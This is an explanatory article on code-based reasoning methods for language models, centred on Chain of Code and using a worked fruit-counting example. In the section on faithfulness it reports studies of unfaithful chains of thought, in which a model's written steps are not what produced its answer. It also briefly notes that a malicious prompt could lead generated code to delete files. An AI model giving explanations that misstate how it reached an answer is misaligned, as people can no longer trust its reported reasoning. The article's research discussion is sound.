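# Code reasoning in which a language model simulates the lines an interpreter cannot run

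## Reasoning in text, reasoning in code, and lines no interpreter can run

A large language model learns from a great deal of text to continue text it is given. It can answer a question directly or write out intermediate steps first. In one family of methods, the model writes these steps as a program, an interpreter runs the lines it can, and the model predicts the results of the rest. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known method of this kind. Related designs use no interpreter, and the model predicts the effect of every line.

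An interpreter is software, such as Python, that runs code exactly and gives the same result each time for the same input and program state. The state is the program's variables and their values at a given moment. After the line `x = 2`, for example, the state includes `x` with the value 2. A language model produces text that is likely given the text before it, so it may predict the result of a line of code incorrectly, or predict different results on different attempts.

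These methods combine several older ones, and a small question is enough to compare them:

> Someone owns one orange, one violin, two peaches, one apple, one pepper and three plums. How many of these things are fruits?

This example is slightly reworded from Li and colleagues, who give the answer as 7, leaving out the pepper. A method has to pick out the fruits, which depends on what the words mean, and then add up their numbers, which is plain arithmetic.

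### Chain of thought

In free-form chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning in ordinary language before it answers. Wei and colleagues introduced the technique in 2022 as a way of prompting. A few worked examples go in front of the question, each with its own question, steps and answer, and the model continues in the same manner. For the fruit question the output might be:

> The orange is one fruit. The violin is not a fruit. Two peaches make three, and the apple makes four. The pepper is a vegetable. Three plums make seven. The answer is 7.

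When a model reasons in text, any sentence can serve as a step, so the format suits almost any question. Its weakness is that the model produces "three plums make seven" by predicting words, just as it produces "the pepper is a vegetable". Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) argued in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* that language models are badly suited to calculation because they make arithmetic errors, especially with large numbers, cannot solve complex equations, and are inefficient at expressing a calculation that repeats many times. If each addition comes out right 90% of the time, the chance of getting fifty in a row right is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%.

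In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) measured how large numbers affect a model's accuracy on maths problems. They took GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, which made the arithmetic harder without changing the reasoning. Using chain of thought, Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, solved 65.6% of the original problems and 23.1% of the altered ones. In 16 of the 25 cases the researchers examined, the model wrote nearly the same steps for both versions, so its errors in those cases were in the arithmetic.

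Chain of thought is easy to apply to questions of meaning, but there is little evidence that it improves the answers. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Writing out steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with the steps and 56.1% without. They also found that the technique helps mostly with carrying out a calculation the model has already planned, which an external solver does better. Their evidence covers prompting in models from 2024 and earlier.

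### Programs for an interpreter

In late 2022 two groups independently moved the calculation out of the model. In Program of Thoughts, from Chen and colleagues, and in PAL (short for "program-aided language models"), from Gao and colleagues, the model writes a Python program, Python runs it, and the result is the answer. A PAL-style program for the fruit question could look like this:

```
# note: not counting the violin or the pepper
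fruits = {"orange": 1, "peach": 2, "apple": 1, "plum": 3}
answer = sum(fruits.values())
```

Python returns 7 every time the program runs, and it handles large numbers just as reliably. On the GSM8K problems altered to use large numbers, PAL scored 61.2%, down from 72.0% on the originals, a far smaller drop than chain of thought had. Program of Thoughts raised Codex's average over seven sets of maths and finance questions from 56.7% to 68.9%. A stronger model narrows the gap on easy problems. With GPT-4, Chen and colleagues report 92.0% for chain of thought and 97.2% for programs on GSM8K, but 58.2% and 74.0% respectively on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports.

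The interpreter accounts for much of this. When Gao and colleagues had Codex write the same kind of program but predict the result instead of running it in Python, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%.

Python runs a wrong program just as exactly as a right one, however. Chen and colleagues went through 198 failures on another set of financial questions. In 47% of them the model had put the wrong values into the variables, in 33% it had set up the wrong calculation, and in 15% it had done both. (They judged the remaining 5% to be correct after all.)

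In the fruit program, the model drops the violin and the pepper while writing the code, before Python starts. The only explanation left for a reader is a comment, which Python ignores and the model might not have written. The example in Gao and colleagues' own prompt treats a list of vegetables and furniture the same way, and it works well. PAL reached 96.7% on such counting questions, against 73.0% for chain of thought. But no line that runs settles the half of the question that depends on meaning, which is deciding what counts as a fruit.

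### Scratchpads

In an older technique, the model works through a program without an interpreter. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had models write intermediate results into a stretch of text they called a scratchpad. They reasoned that the Transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, cannot fit a long calculation into a single pass because it uses a fixed number of layers of computation for each piece of text it produces. Writing down intermediate results gives the model more passes and lets it look back at earlier results.

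For programs, the scratchpad holds an execution trace: each line in the order in which it runs, followed by the values of the variables after it. Applied to the fruit question, with the sorting already done, a simplified trace would be:

```
total = 0         state: {total: 0}
total += 1        state: {total: 1}     (orange)
total += 2        state: {total: 3}     (peaches)
total += 1        state: {total: 4}     (apple)
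total += 3        state: {total: 7}     (plums)
answer = total    state: {total: 7, answer: 7}
```

The model predicts every value on the right. On 200 small artificial Python programs, a model fine-tuned on traces got 41.5% right, and one fine-tuned on final outputs alone got 20%. With only a few examples in the prompt, the model got 26.5% right with traces and 11% without them, although Nye and colleagues had to relax the scoring for the traces because the model kept giving the final value under the wrong variable name. On programs written by people, fine-tuning on the 374 available problems gave 5% with traces and 10% with final outputs alone. Adding more training data, including programs the model had generated, significantly improved the results with traces.

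Those figures are for a 2021 model and don't measure current ones, but the format itself has two limits. Traces grow with the computation, and only 212 of the 500 test problems had traces short enough for that model to write. Today's models can write much more, but the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists long scratchpads as hard to use reliably. It also notes that nothing in a scratchpad checks whether each state follows from the one before. If the model writes `total: 5` after the apple, the trace continues from 5 even if that is wrong.

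### Why `is_fruit` has no code

A programmer who wanted the sorting to appear in the program would give it a line of its own:

```
items = {"orange": 1, "violin": 1, "peach": 2,
         "apple": 1, "pepper": 1, "plum": 3}
num_fruits = 0
for name in items:
    if is_fruit(name):
        num_fruits += items[name]
answer = num_fruits
```

This is close to the program that Li and colleagues use. It contains the whole method, but Python stops with an error at the first call to `is_fruit` because nobody has defined that function.

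A function that decides whether a word names a fruit could check a list, but the list would have to cover every fruit that a question might mention, with plurals, spellings and regional names. Even a complete list would not settle whether a pepper counts, since it is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook. The right answer depends on who is asking and why, which the function can't tell from the word "pepper" alone. Sarcasm is harder still. Li and colleagues give the example of a function that detects sarcasm in a sentence, and they call the edge cases "insurmountable". Lines that call such functions are semantic lines. Their results depend on meaning or on knowledge of the world, and no working code exists for them.

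Sprague and colleagues count a problem as symbolic if a natural and widely agreed formal system covers it, as arithmetic covers 12 × 4. Their example of a non-symbolic problem is a question about where on a river a person can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. One could build a formal model of rivers and cups, but no standard one exists. Other problems, including the fruit question, fall between the two. They combine formal structure with everyday knowledge, like a murder mystery in which the culprit is whoever had motive, means and opportunity. To put such a problem into formal terms, a language model has to add information that the question does not contain, as the PAL-style program above did when it left out the pepper.

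If every line must run, the model has to make any semantic judgements while it writes the program, or the method cannot handle the question. Making them in advance is easy with six kinds of object. But to count the sarcastic sentences in an essay of several hundred, the model would have to write several hundred judgements into the program as data, and the program would do little more than count them. Chen and colleagues suspected that Program of Thoughts was "not the best option" for commonsense questions. They also let the model finish some maths problems in text. In one, a program calculates that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, and the model then converts this to a clock time and picks the matching option.

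### Faithful, plausible and correct

Besides accuracy, one reason to write reasoning as code is to know where an answer came from, which is usually called faithfulness. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar et al., 2023) follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in calling an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. A faithful or plausible explanation can still accompany a wrong answer.

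Plausibility, correctness and faithfulness can easily occur without one another. Suppose a model has seen the fruit question in training and recalls the 7, but still writes out a count from orange to plums. The explanation is plausible and the answer is correct, but the explanation is unfaithful because the model didn't use the count to get the answer. Now suppose a program lists the violin among the fruits and Python returns 8. The answer is wrong, but the program faithfully shows how it was produced. Lyu and colleagues show a more obvious failure in a chain of thought on GSM8K, where the final answer is 0 but none of the steps before it mention a 0.

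Not everyone uses "faithful" in this way. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives two definitions. Under the first, a chain is faithful when its steps and answer match the true ones. This tests correctness and cannot distinguish step-by-step reasoning from an explanation made up afterwards. The second is based on what the answer depends on. Let q be the question, s the written steps and a the answer, so that a = f(q, s). The model reasons through its steps if f depends only on s, whereas the steps have no effect on the answer if f depends only on q. This second definition is much closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the steps must name all the causally important factors and correctly describe how these led to the output.

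An ordinary chain of thought does not have to meet any of these conditions, because the model still has the question in its context when it writes the answer. Experiments have found cases where the reasons a model gave were not the ones that led to its answer.

### Faithful CoT

Lyu and colleagues dealt with this by giving the last step to a solver instead of the model. Their design, Faithful CoT (CoT stands for "chain of thought"), has two stages. In the first, Translation, the model turns the question into a chain that mixes English comments with code. For maths problems, the model uses the comments to break the question into subquestions and record which depend on which, along with the support for each, either a phrase from the question or outside knowledge such as the number of days in a week. In the second, Problem Solving, a deterministic solver runs the code and produces the answer.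 Depending on the task, the solver may be Python, a planner or an engine for logical rules.

The solver receives the code but not the question, so in the notation above, a = f(s), without q. This design is faithful by construction because the answer is computed from the stated steps. The paper claims a guarantee of faithfulness on this ground. It also reports that, with Codex, Faithful CoT was more accurate than standard chain of thought on 9 of 10 benchmarks, with relative gains from 3.4% on planning to 21.4% on working out family relationships.

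The authors acknowledge several of the guarantee's limits. They do not claim that the Translation stage is interpretable, so it remains unknown why the model wrote one program rather than another. Their main experiments also don't force the English comments to agree with the code, and only the code determines the answer. A comment could describe the pepper as a vegetable, for example, and the next line could count it anyway.

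The model adds outside knowledge before the step that the guarantee covers. One of their questions is whether a pear would sink in water. The model first answers two subquestions in English, about the densities of a pear and of water, then writes the densities into the program as facts. The solver compares them exactly, but it uses whatever densities the model wrote. On the fruit question, the claim that "a pepper is not a fruit" would enter the program in the same way.

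*Logic-LM* (2023), a similar design for logic puzzles, describes its reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense does not require this condition, because an answer that a solver computes from a mistaken formulation still follows from that formulation, even though it is incorrect. A more practical condition is that the code must run. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists brittleness to syntax errors as a drawback of relying on external solvers, and a call to an undefined `is_fruit` stops a program just as a missing bracket does.

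Chain of Code lets a program call a function that Python cannot run, so the program can stay as a programmer would like to write it, with the test for fruit on its own line. Python runs the loop and does the addition. When it fails on `is_fruit("pepper")`, the language model supplies `False` and the program continues. A reader can find the judgement about the pepper in the program, but that judgement is a prediction in the middle of a computation that Faithful CoT left entirely to the solver.

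## How Chain of Code divides a program between interpreter and model

Chain of Code has a Generation stage, in which the language model writes the program, and an Execution stage, in which Python and the model run it one line at a time. Li and colleagues released the method in December 2023 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2024. They relied on examples in the prompt and did not train the model for either stage.

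### Writing the program

In most of the Chain of Code experiments, the prompt contains three example questions with worked programs, followed by a new question. The examples usually come from the same family of problems as the new question. In a harder setting they come from other families, so they show the format but not how to solve the new kind of problem.

The main model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a completion model, which continues the text it receives instead of replying to it as a chat model does. Li and colleagues chose it because it follows examples in a prompt more readily than chat models do. To use the method with GPT-4, they had to instruct it to pretend to be a completion model and stick to the pattern of the examples.

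The program may mix working code, pseudocode and plain language. The programs that Li and colleagues print are mostly ordinary Python, with calls to functions that have descriptive names but no code behind them. One program picks the film most similar to four others from a list of options. With shorter variable names, its main lines are:

```
liked   = ["Batman", "The Mask", "The Fugitive", "Pretty Woman"]
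details = get_movie_genre_and_year(liked, ret_type="list[tuple[str, int]]")
best    = get_most_similar_movie(choices, liked, details, ret_type="str")
answer  = letters[best] if best in letters else None
```

The `ret_type` entries are return-type hints. The first specifies a list of pairs, each containing a string and an integer, and the model produces a list that begins `('action', 1989)`. Python never uses the hint because the call fails, so only the model can act on it. Li and colleagues do not describe any step that checks the result against the hint. Some of their programs, including the one for the fruit question, have no hints.

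The model also decides which steps to leave undefined as it writes the program, and these need not be semantic. In one question, three books are on a shelf, with the red book on the far right and the blue book to the right of the green one. The model's program records these facts and then calls an undefined function, `generate_full_order`. A few lines of Python could try every order and keep the one that fits, but the model did not write them, so it has to predict the order itself. It correctly predicts green, blue, red.

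The model can also answer a semantic question before the program runs, as in the PAL-style fruit program. Li and colleagues tested their method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks for language models. One task consists of counting questions like the one about fruit. Python alone got 98% of those right, so nearly all the programs for that task must have run without a call such as `is_fruit`.

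### Running one line at a time

Python has a built-in way to deal with errors. When a line fails, Python raises an exception, which is a signal that names the problem, such as an undefined function or a division by zero. A programmer can put code in a `try` block and write an `except` block that runs only if an exception occurs. Chain of Code uses this to decide who handles each line. In pseudocode, the procedure that Li and colleagues describe is roughly:

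```
state = {}; history = []
line = first line of the program
while there is a line to run:
    try:
        Python runs the line and updates state
    except any exception:
        text = model(question, earlier lines, history, line)
        update state with parse(text)
    add the line and its changes to history
    line = next line, as the loops and branches require
return state["answer"]
```

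When Python fails on a line, the model receives the question, the earlier lines and the history of the program state, and it writes the next state. It may reason in ordinary language first. Li and colleagues call the model in this role an LMulator, from "LM" (language model) and "emulator". A parser converts its text output, such as `{object_is_fruit = True}`, into a Python value that the next line can use.

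Their smallest example has three lines:

```
answer = 0
answer += is_sarcastic("you don't say")
answer += 1
```

Python runs the first line and sets `answer` to 0. It fails on the second, so the model writes the new state, `{answer = 1}`. Python then runs the third line and gets 2.

On the second line, the model judged the sentence to be sarcastic and added the result to 0 (Python counts `True` as 1 in a sum). The conference slides by Li and colleagues show the model answering a call to `detect_sarcasm` with just `True` or `False`, but in the paper's procedure it predicts the effect of the whole line. How a program is split into lines therefore determines how much exact computation the model has to do. If a loop contains `total += score(review)`, the model does every addition, but Python does the adding if the program first stores the score with `s = score(review)` and then runs `total +=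 s`.

Another of the printed programs shows how much work a single line can leave to the model. The question is which of two phrases has its adjectives in the usual English order, and the program contains a table that numbers the kinds of adjective: size is 2, shape 4, colour 5, origin 6 and material 7. One line calls the undefined function `get_adjective_type` for each adjective, looks up its number in the table and collects the numbers in a list. Python could do the lookups, but the function call fails, so the model simulates the whole line. For "small grey square cloth Japanese shoe" the list should be 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, but the trace in the paper has 2, 5, 4, 6, without the 7 for "cloth".

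This may be a mistake in the figure rather than the model's, since the figure's list of adjectives, which Python computes, is also one item short. It does not affect the answer. The program counts how often a number is higher than the one before it, and the phrase scores 2 with or without the missing item, while the correctly ordered phrase scores 4.

### The fruit question, step by step

The fruit program by Li and colleagues stores the judgement in a variable, `object_is_fruit = is_fruit(object)`, and branches on it in the next line, `if object_is_fruit:`. The model outputs a new state, which consists of variables and their values, and the shorter `if is_fruit(object):` would have no variable to hold the result. All of their printed programs that branch on a judgement first store it in a variable.

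The run begins like this:

```
LINE                                    RUN BY   CHANGE IN STATE
objects = {"orange": 1, ...}            Python   objects = {"orange": 1, ...}
num_fruits = 0                          Python   num_fruits = 0
for object in objects:                  Python   object = "orange"
    object_is_fruit = is_fruit(object)  model    object_is_fruit = True
    if object_is_fruit:                 Python   (none)
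        num_fruits += objects[object]   Python   num_fruits = 1
```

Python then goes back to the `for` line and takes the next object. The six passes through the loop are:

| `object` (from Python) | `object_is_fruit` (from the model) | `num_fruits` after the pass (from Python) |
|---|---|---|
| orange | True | 1 |
| violin | False | 1 |
| peaches | True | 3 |
| apple | True | 4 |
| pepper | False | 4 |
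| plum | True | 7 |

Finally, Python runs `answer = num_fruits`, and the answer is 7. If each pass counts separately, Python has run 19 lines and the model has simulated 6.

The `if` line determines which line runs next but changes no variable. For the violin, the model supplies `False`, and Python skips the addition. Li and colleagues say that sharing one state between Python and the model lets the method handle any arrangement of loops and branches. They do not explain how their software tracks its position in a loop, which takes some extra work because Python cannot run a `for` line without the loop's body.

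When the model reaches the pepper, its context contains the original question, the earlier lines and its own answers for the orange, violin, peaches and apple, so it can use all of these as well as the word "pepper" to make its prediction.

### A date calculation between two predictions

The model makes six separate judgements in the fruit program, and none of them depends on a calculation. In another example from Li and colleagues, an exact step sits between two predictions, and each step needs the result of the one before. The question is which holiday falls 314 days after Valentine's Day in 2024. The program has four lines:

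```
LINE                                    RUN BY   CHANGE IN STATE
from datetime import date, timedelta    Python   (none)
day1 = get_valentines_day_date(2024)    model    day1 = 14 February 2024
day2 = day1 + timedelta(days=314)       Python   day2 = 24 December 2024
answer = get_holiday(day2)              model    answer = "Christmas Eve"
```

The first line loads Python's date tools. Python then fails on `get_valentines_day_date`, and the model supplies the date. The third line is the hard part for a language model because it requires counting across ten months of different lengths, including a 29-day February, but Python does this exactly. The model then recognises 24 December as Christmas Eve.

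Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4 the question in October 2023. It was right 0% of the time when answering directly, 35% with chain of thought, and 100% with Chain of Code. They chose this example to show the method at its best. They also report that by December 2023, the current GPT-4 wrote code for the question without being asked to use Chain of Code and reached the same answer.

The third line can run only if `day1` is a Python date, because Python cannot add 314 days to text. The model writes its result as a Python expression, `date(year=2024, month=2, day=14)`, which the parser has to turn into a date. But Li and colleagues describe their parser as producing Python's built-in types, such as dictionaries and tuples, and dates are not among these. The parser must either handle some other types too or run the model's text as code, but they do not say which.

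### Reading out the answer

When the program ends, Chain of Code takes the value of the variable `answer` as its result. This may be a number, text or, for multiple-choice questions, the letter of an option. Python computes the value in the fruit program, but the model writes it in the date program because the model simulates the last line.

If an error is irrecoverable, the model states the answer itself, in the same position as the answers in its prompt's examples. Li and colleagues do not define "irrecoverable". An ordinary exception would not qualify, since the model already takes over whenever one occurs. More likely cases are a state that the parser cannot read or a program that never sets `answer`. The model then answers from an unfinished run, and its answer looks the same as a completed program's result unless the software records which one it was.

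### Trying the whole program first

Interleaved execution takes some effort to build, so Li and colleagues also tested two simpler variants. Both try to run the entire program in Python and use its result as the answer if it finishes. Otherwise, the model simulates the entire program. In one variant, the model writes only the final answer. In the other, it first writes out the state after each line, as in a scratchpad.

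With the fruit program, Python runs until the first call to `is_fruit`, and then the model takes over the rest, including the additions. With the date program, the model has to count the 314 days itself. A program that Python can run in full gives the same result under all three versions. On BIG-Bench Hard, the variants averaged 80% without the intermediate states and 82% with them, compared with 84% for interleaving. Li and colleagues consider both variants reasonable alternatives.

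The Chain of Code paper predicts that variants in which the model simulates the whole program will do much worse when the program has to fetch something from outside, such as an image or a database entry, and the model has to interpret it. In these variants, the model must also predict what the camera or database would have returned, and it has no way to find out.

### The robot tasks

A set of robot tasks puts the program in exactly this position. Li and colleagues used an arm with a suction gripper and a camera on its wrist, set up over a table of small objects. Python could call three working functions:

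- `detect_objects` returned a list of the objects in view. (It used two other AI systems, one to name the objects and one to locate them.)
- `pick_place` picked up one object and put it on top of another.
- `say` spoke a sentence to the user.

The prompt contained one example, in which the robot serves a meal that fits the user's dietary restrictions. The model had to write programs for seven new instructions, such as packing a vegan lunch box, putting everything made of paper into the grass-coloured container, and responding to "My steak is too bland. Can you help?" One instruction mixed English and Chinese.

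For the instruction to sort the objects into a compost bin and a recycling bin, the program first calls `detect_objects`, which Python runs. To find each bin, the program loops through the objects, and the model simulates a call such as `match_description(obj, "compost bin")` for each one, returning `True` or `False`. For each remaining object, the model simulates `is_compostable`, Python takes the matching branch, and `pick_place` moves the arm. In the run shown in the paper, an orange peel went into the compost and a Post-it note into the recycling.

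Python alone would stop at the first call to `match_description`. A model simulating the whole program could neither see the table nor move the arm. In the two simpler variants, Python would run `detect_objects` and then fail there, and the model would simulate the program from the beginning and have to make up the objects. Only the interleaved version could therefore do these tasks.

Li and colleagues report that the method solved all seven tasks, which shows that one program can combine real actions with simulated judgements. They do not report how many attempts each task took or how often the robot failed, so the method's reliability is unknown from this demonstration.

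### Where the hand-off fails

The method treats an exception as a sign that a line needs the model. This works for `is_fruit`, but Python raises exceptions for many other reasons. The fruit program stores the peaches under the name "peaches". If a later line looked up `objects["peach"]`, Python would raise an exception for the missing entry, and the model would simulate the line, probably writing 2 because the question mentions two peaches. The program would continue with the correct value, but the model would have predicted something Python should have looked up exactly, and nobody would notice the bug.

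This makes the method tolerant of mistakes in the code, which may account for some of its accuracy. Li and colleagues class the benchmark's task on dates among those that Python can run. Python alone got 59% of the task's questions right, and interleaving got 75%, so the model evidently finished some programs on which Python had failed. The scores do not show how many of those failures came from bugs and how many from calls to undefined functions.

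A narrower rule could pass a line to the model only when a name is undefined. That would still let through any misspelled variable, and it would break one of the published programs. The composting program contains this line:

```
is_compostable = is_compostable(obj, ret_type="bool")
```

For the first object, `is_compostable` is undefined, so the model supplies a value, which the program stores under the same name. By the second object, `is_compostable` is a variable that holds `True` or `False`, and Python raises a different exception because it cannot call a Boolean as a function. The program keeps working only because Chain of Code passes any line that raises an exception to the model, whatever the type of exception.

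A broad rule has a further risk with a robot. The program for the bland steak calls `pick_place` to put salt on the steak without first checking that there is salt on the table. If `pick_place` raised an exception because it could not find the salt, the model would simulate the line and could write a state in which the steak has been salted, even though the arm had not moved.

The opposite failure occurs when a line runs but does the wrong thing. Suppose a program uses `longest = max(titles)` to find the longest film in a list of titles. Python's `max` function returns the title that comes last in alphabetical order. Python raises no exception, so the model doesn't simulate the line. The same happens if the model writes its own `is_fruit` function using a short list that omits plums.

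Code that handles errors can keep the model from correcting them. The last line of the film program checks whether the model's chosen title is among the options and, if it is not, sets `answer` to `None`, Python's word for "no value". If the model wrote "Lion King" for the option "The Lion King", the check would fail and the program would end without an answer. Without the check, Python would raise an exception, and the model could then try to work out which option was meant.

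Li and colleagues point out another limit, which comes from passing the program's state between the interpreter and the model as text. Numbers, lists and dictionaries can be converted to text and back intact, but this may not be true of a custom object, such as one defined to represent a bank account. The model cannot change such an object while it simulates a line. They suggest using a standard format to convert each object to text and back, which would work for any object that supports the format.

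Chain of Code reports that its method needs more context and computing time than writing an answer in one go. In its example of counting countries, the question lists more than 160 places someone has visited. The program loops over them, calling `get_country` for each and adding the result to a set, which keeps only one copy of each country. That takes more than 160 calls to the model. If each call includes the question and the full history, the last one contains the results of every earlier pass, and the total text the model has to read grows roughly with the square of the number of places.

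Chain of Code runs whatever program the model writes as if it were harmless. For example, a malicious prompt could lead the model to write code that deletes files, and Python would run it without raising an exception. Li and colleagues say that anyone who deploys the method would need additional safeguards against harmful code before running any.

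## Designs in which the model simulates the whole program or is called as a function

Chain of Code uses the model to simulate a line only when Python fails to run it. Some other methods use no interpreter, and the model predicts the effect of every line. In others, the program contains a working function that sends a question to a model and returns the reply, so Python can run every line, including those that need a judgement.

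### CoGEX

In *Learning to Reason via Program Generation, Emulation, and Search*, Weir, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) trained small models to write and simulate pseudo-programs, a method they named CoGEX (Code Generation and Emulated Execution). In a pseudo-program, some functions, such as `is_fruit`, have a name and a description but no working code. Given an instruction and often an input, the model writes a Python function, a call to that function, and the dictionary of results that the call would return. No interpreter runs the code, so even a harmful program would do no damage.

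The training data came from Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers, which GPT-4 converted in three stages. GPT-4 first turned each input and answer into Python data, such as lists and numbers. It then wrote a plan of at most three steps that would also work for other inputs. Finally, it turned the plan into a function, with the steps as comments, and wrote out what the function would return. The prompt allowed calls to undefined functions as long as their names described their purpose.

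An example in that prompt asks for three antonyms of "wonderful". Slightly shortened and without its comments, the function is:

```
def generate_antonyms(num_words, word):
    synonyms = thesaurus_lookup(word)
    antonyms = [lookup_antonyms(s) for s in synonyms]
    all_antonyms = []
    for antonym_list in antonyms:
        all_antonyms.extend(antonym_list)
    return {"synonyms": synonyms, "antonyms": antonyms,
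            "all_antonyms": all_antonyms,
            "answer": all_antonyms[:num_words]}
```

The functions `thesaurus_lookup` and `lookup_antonyms` are undefined. The other lines are ordinary Python, but the model has to predict their results too. In the example, the dictionary contains three synonyms ("amazing", "fantastic" and "terrific"), three antonyms for each, a list of all nine antonyms, and the answer, which is the first three antonyms in that list ("horrible", "abysmal" and "appalling").

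The intermediate results come before the answer to encourage the model to follow the plan. However, GPT-4 already had Alpaca's answer when it wrote them, so it could choose intermediate results that led to that answer. Some of the training programs may therefore reach an answer that a careful simulation would not have produced.

Weir and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama-2 on this data, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B).

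### Searching for one program per task

Because the function takes its input as an argument, one program can serve a whole task, such as naming the emotion in a sentence. A search procedure called CoTACS (CoGEX Task Adaptation via Code Search) looks for such a program using up to 1,000 examples with known answers. In simplified form:

```
search set  = 300 of the 1,000 examples, chosen at random
ranking set = the other 700

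for each example in the search set:
    repeat:
        the model writes a program for this example
        score = accuracy of the program on the search set
    until score reaches a threshold or the attempts run out
    keep this program (or the best so far, if none reached it)

return the k programs with the highest accuracy on the ranking set
```

To score a program, the model simulates it on every example in the set. Each of the 300 programs takes at least 1,000 simulated runs, so one task takes at least 300,000. The search does not change the model's weights, and only the text of the chosen program needs to be stored. With k = 3, the model simulates three programs for each new question and takes the majority answer.

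Searching with only 50 or 200 examples gave an accuracy within a couple of points of the full search in nearly all cases. Choosing from 10 programs instead of 300 lowered accuracy by less than two points on five of seven datasets.

Weir and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks: three kinds of text classification, two sets of commonsense questions, maths word problems, adding large numbers, sorting words, and tracking a coin as people flip it. The average accuracies were:

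| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, two examples in the prompt | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| Alpaca (Llama-2 trained on the original data), no examples | 49.9% | 59.5% |
| CoTACS, 10 examples, one program | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| CoTACS, 1,000 examples, one program | 60.0% | 65.1% |
| CoTACS, 1,000 examples, three programs | 60.8% | 66.1% |

The method was designed to extend programs to tasks such as commonsense reasoning, but its largest gain was in adding numbers, which Python can do perfectly. With three programs, the 13B model got 63.9% of the sums right, against 44.5% for the better baseline. Weir and colleagues accept that an interpreter may be preferable when a precise program exists. On the two sets of commonsense questions, the model scored 64.0% and 65.5%, while the better baseline scored 63.4% on both. When the search had only 10 examples, the model did worse than both baselines on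 those questions.

The baselines also had less information to work with. Alpaca saw no examples of the task. The plain Llama-2 model saw only the two examples most similar to each question, drawn from the same 1,000 that CoTACS used in full to choose its programs. The CoGEX models, unlike Alpaca, were also trained on data that GPT-4 had expanded with plans and intermediate results. Fine-tuning a model on the task's own examples gives a closer comparison. CoTACS beat fine-tuning on four of the nine tasks when fine-tuning used 500 examples, but fine-tuning was stronger with many more. All these figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

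When the model wrote a new program for each question instead of reusing one, accuracy fell substantially on every task except sorting words and adding numbers. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the search. A program written for one question can be too specific to reuse. For example, one written for a question about social situations tries to work out "what action Sasha needs to take".

In the other experiment, Weir and colleagues replaced the programs with plans in English but kept the training and search. The plans did as well as code on the classification tasks and on sorting words, but much worse on coin flips, sums and maths word problems. Writing code seems to help when a task resembles a computation, even if no interpreter runs the code.

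A program that works for a whole task can contain very little reasoning. One of the chosen programs for maths problems has three steps, which identify the key numbers, "understand" the problem and perform the appropriate operations. Each step calls an undefined function, and the program doesn't specify whether to add or subtract. For a problem in which someone starts with 36 cookies, gives away 14 and eats 10, the model correctly predicts 12, but it does the whole calculation inside one call.

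The intermediate results can be wrong even when the answer is right. In one question, a coin starts heads up, two people flip it and two others do not. The 13B model recorded "heads" after each flip and answered "heads". The answer is correct because the second flip undoes the first, but the model should have recorded "tails" after the first flip.

### Think-and-Execute

*Language Models as Compilers* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also uses one program for a whole task, but with prompting instead of training. Its method, Think-and-Execute, has two stages. In the Think stage, a model is given a few questions from a task, identifies the logic they share and writes it as pseudocode. In the Execute stage, a model is given the pseudocode and a new question, and simulates the pseudocode while writing out intermediate results. The two stages can use different models, so a large model can write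 the pseudocode for a smaller one.

The method was more accurate overall than chain of thought or Program of Thoughts on seven algorithmic tasks, including following directions and tracking objects as people swap them. Pseudocode also guided the models better than a plan in English did, which agrees with the CoGEX results for tasks that resemble a computation.

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, had a model solve 40 algorithmic tasks either by reasoning in English or by writing code and simulating it. Simulating code was only 0.15 percentage points more accurate than reasoning in English. When an interpreter ran the code, accuracy was 31.6 points higher than with English. Part of the gain from Think-and-Execute may therefore come from working out a task's logic in advance, although this would not explain why its pseudocode did better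 than English plans.

Other methods that need no interpreter include Program Trace Prompting, which puts worked traces of a program in the prompt, and FLARE, in which the model writes a logic program and simulates the search for an answer.

### Programs that call a model

If a program needs a judgement from a model, it can call the model directly. A programmer could define `is_fruit` like this:

```
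def is_fruit(name):
    reply = ask_model("Is this a fruit? Answer yes or no: " + name)
    return reply == "yes"
```

Here `ask_model` is defined as a function that sends text to a language model and returns its reply, so Python can run the whole fruit program without raising an exception.

This approach is older than Chain of Code. *Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages* (2022) introduced Binder, a system for answering questions about tables. Its programs are in Python or SQL, a language for querying databases, and they can call a model wherever they would otherwise name a column or a value. In one example, a table of shirts lists the country where each was made, but the question depends on whether that country is in North America. The expression `f_col("North America?"; Made_in)` has a model answer this for the countries in the `Made_in` column, and SQL can use the answers like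 any other column. If a table called `items` held the things from the fruit question, the query could be:

```
SELECT SUM(number) FROM items
WHERE f_col("Is it a fruit?"; name) = 'yes'
```

Another function, `f_val`, returns a single value instead of a column. This is useful for questions such as which shirt best suits a formal event, because it is hard to give every shirt a formality score that SQL could sort by.

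ViperGPT (Surís et al., 2023) applies the same idea to images. A language model writes a Python program whose functions call other models, for example to find objects in a picture or answer a simple question about part of it. To work out how many muffins each child in a photo should get for a fair split, the program finds the muffins and the children, counts both and divides.

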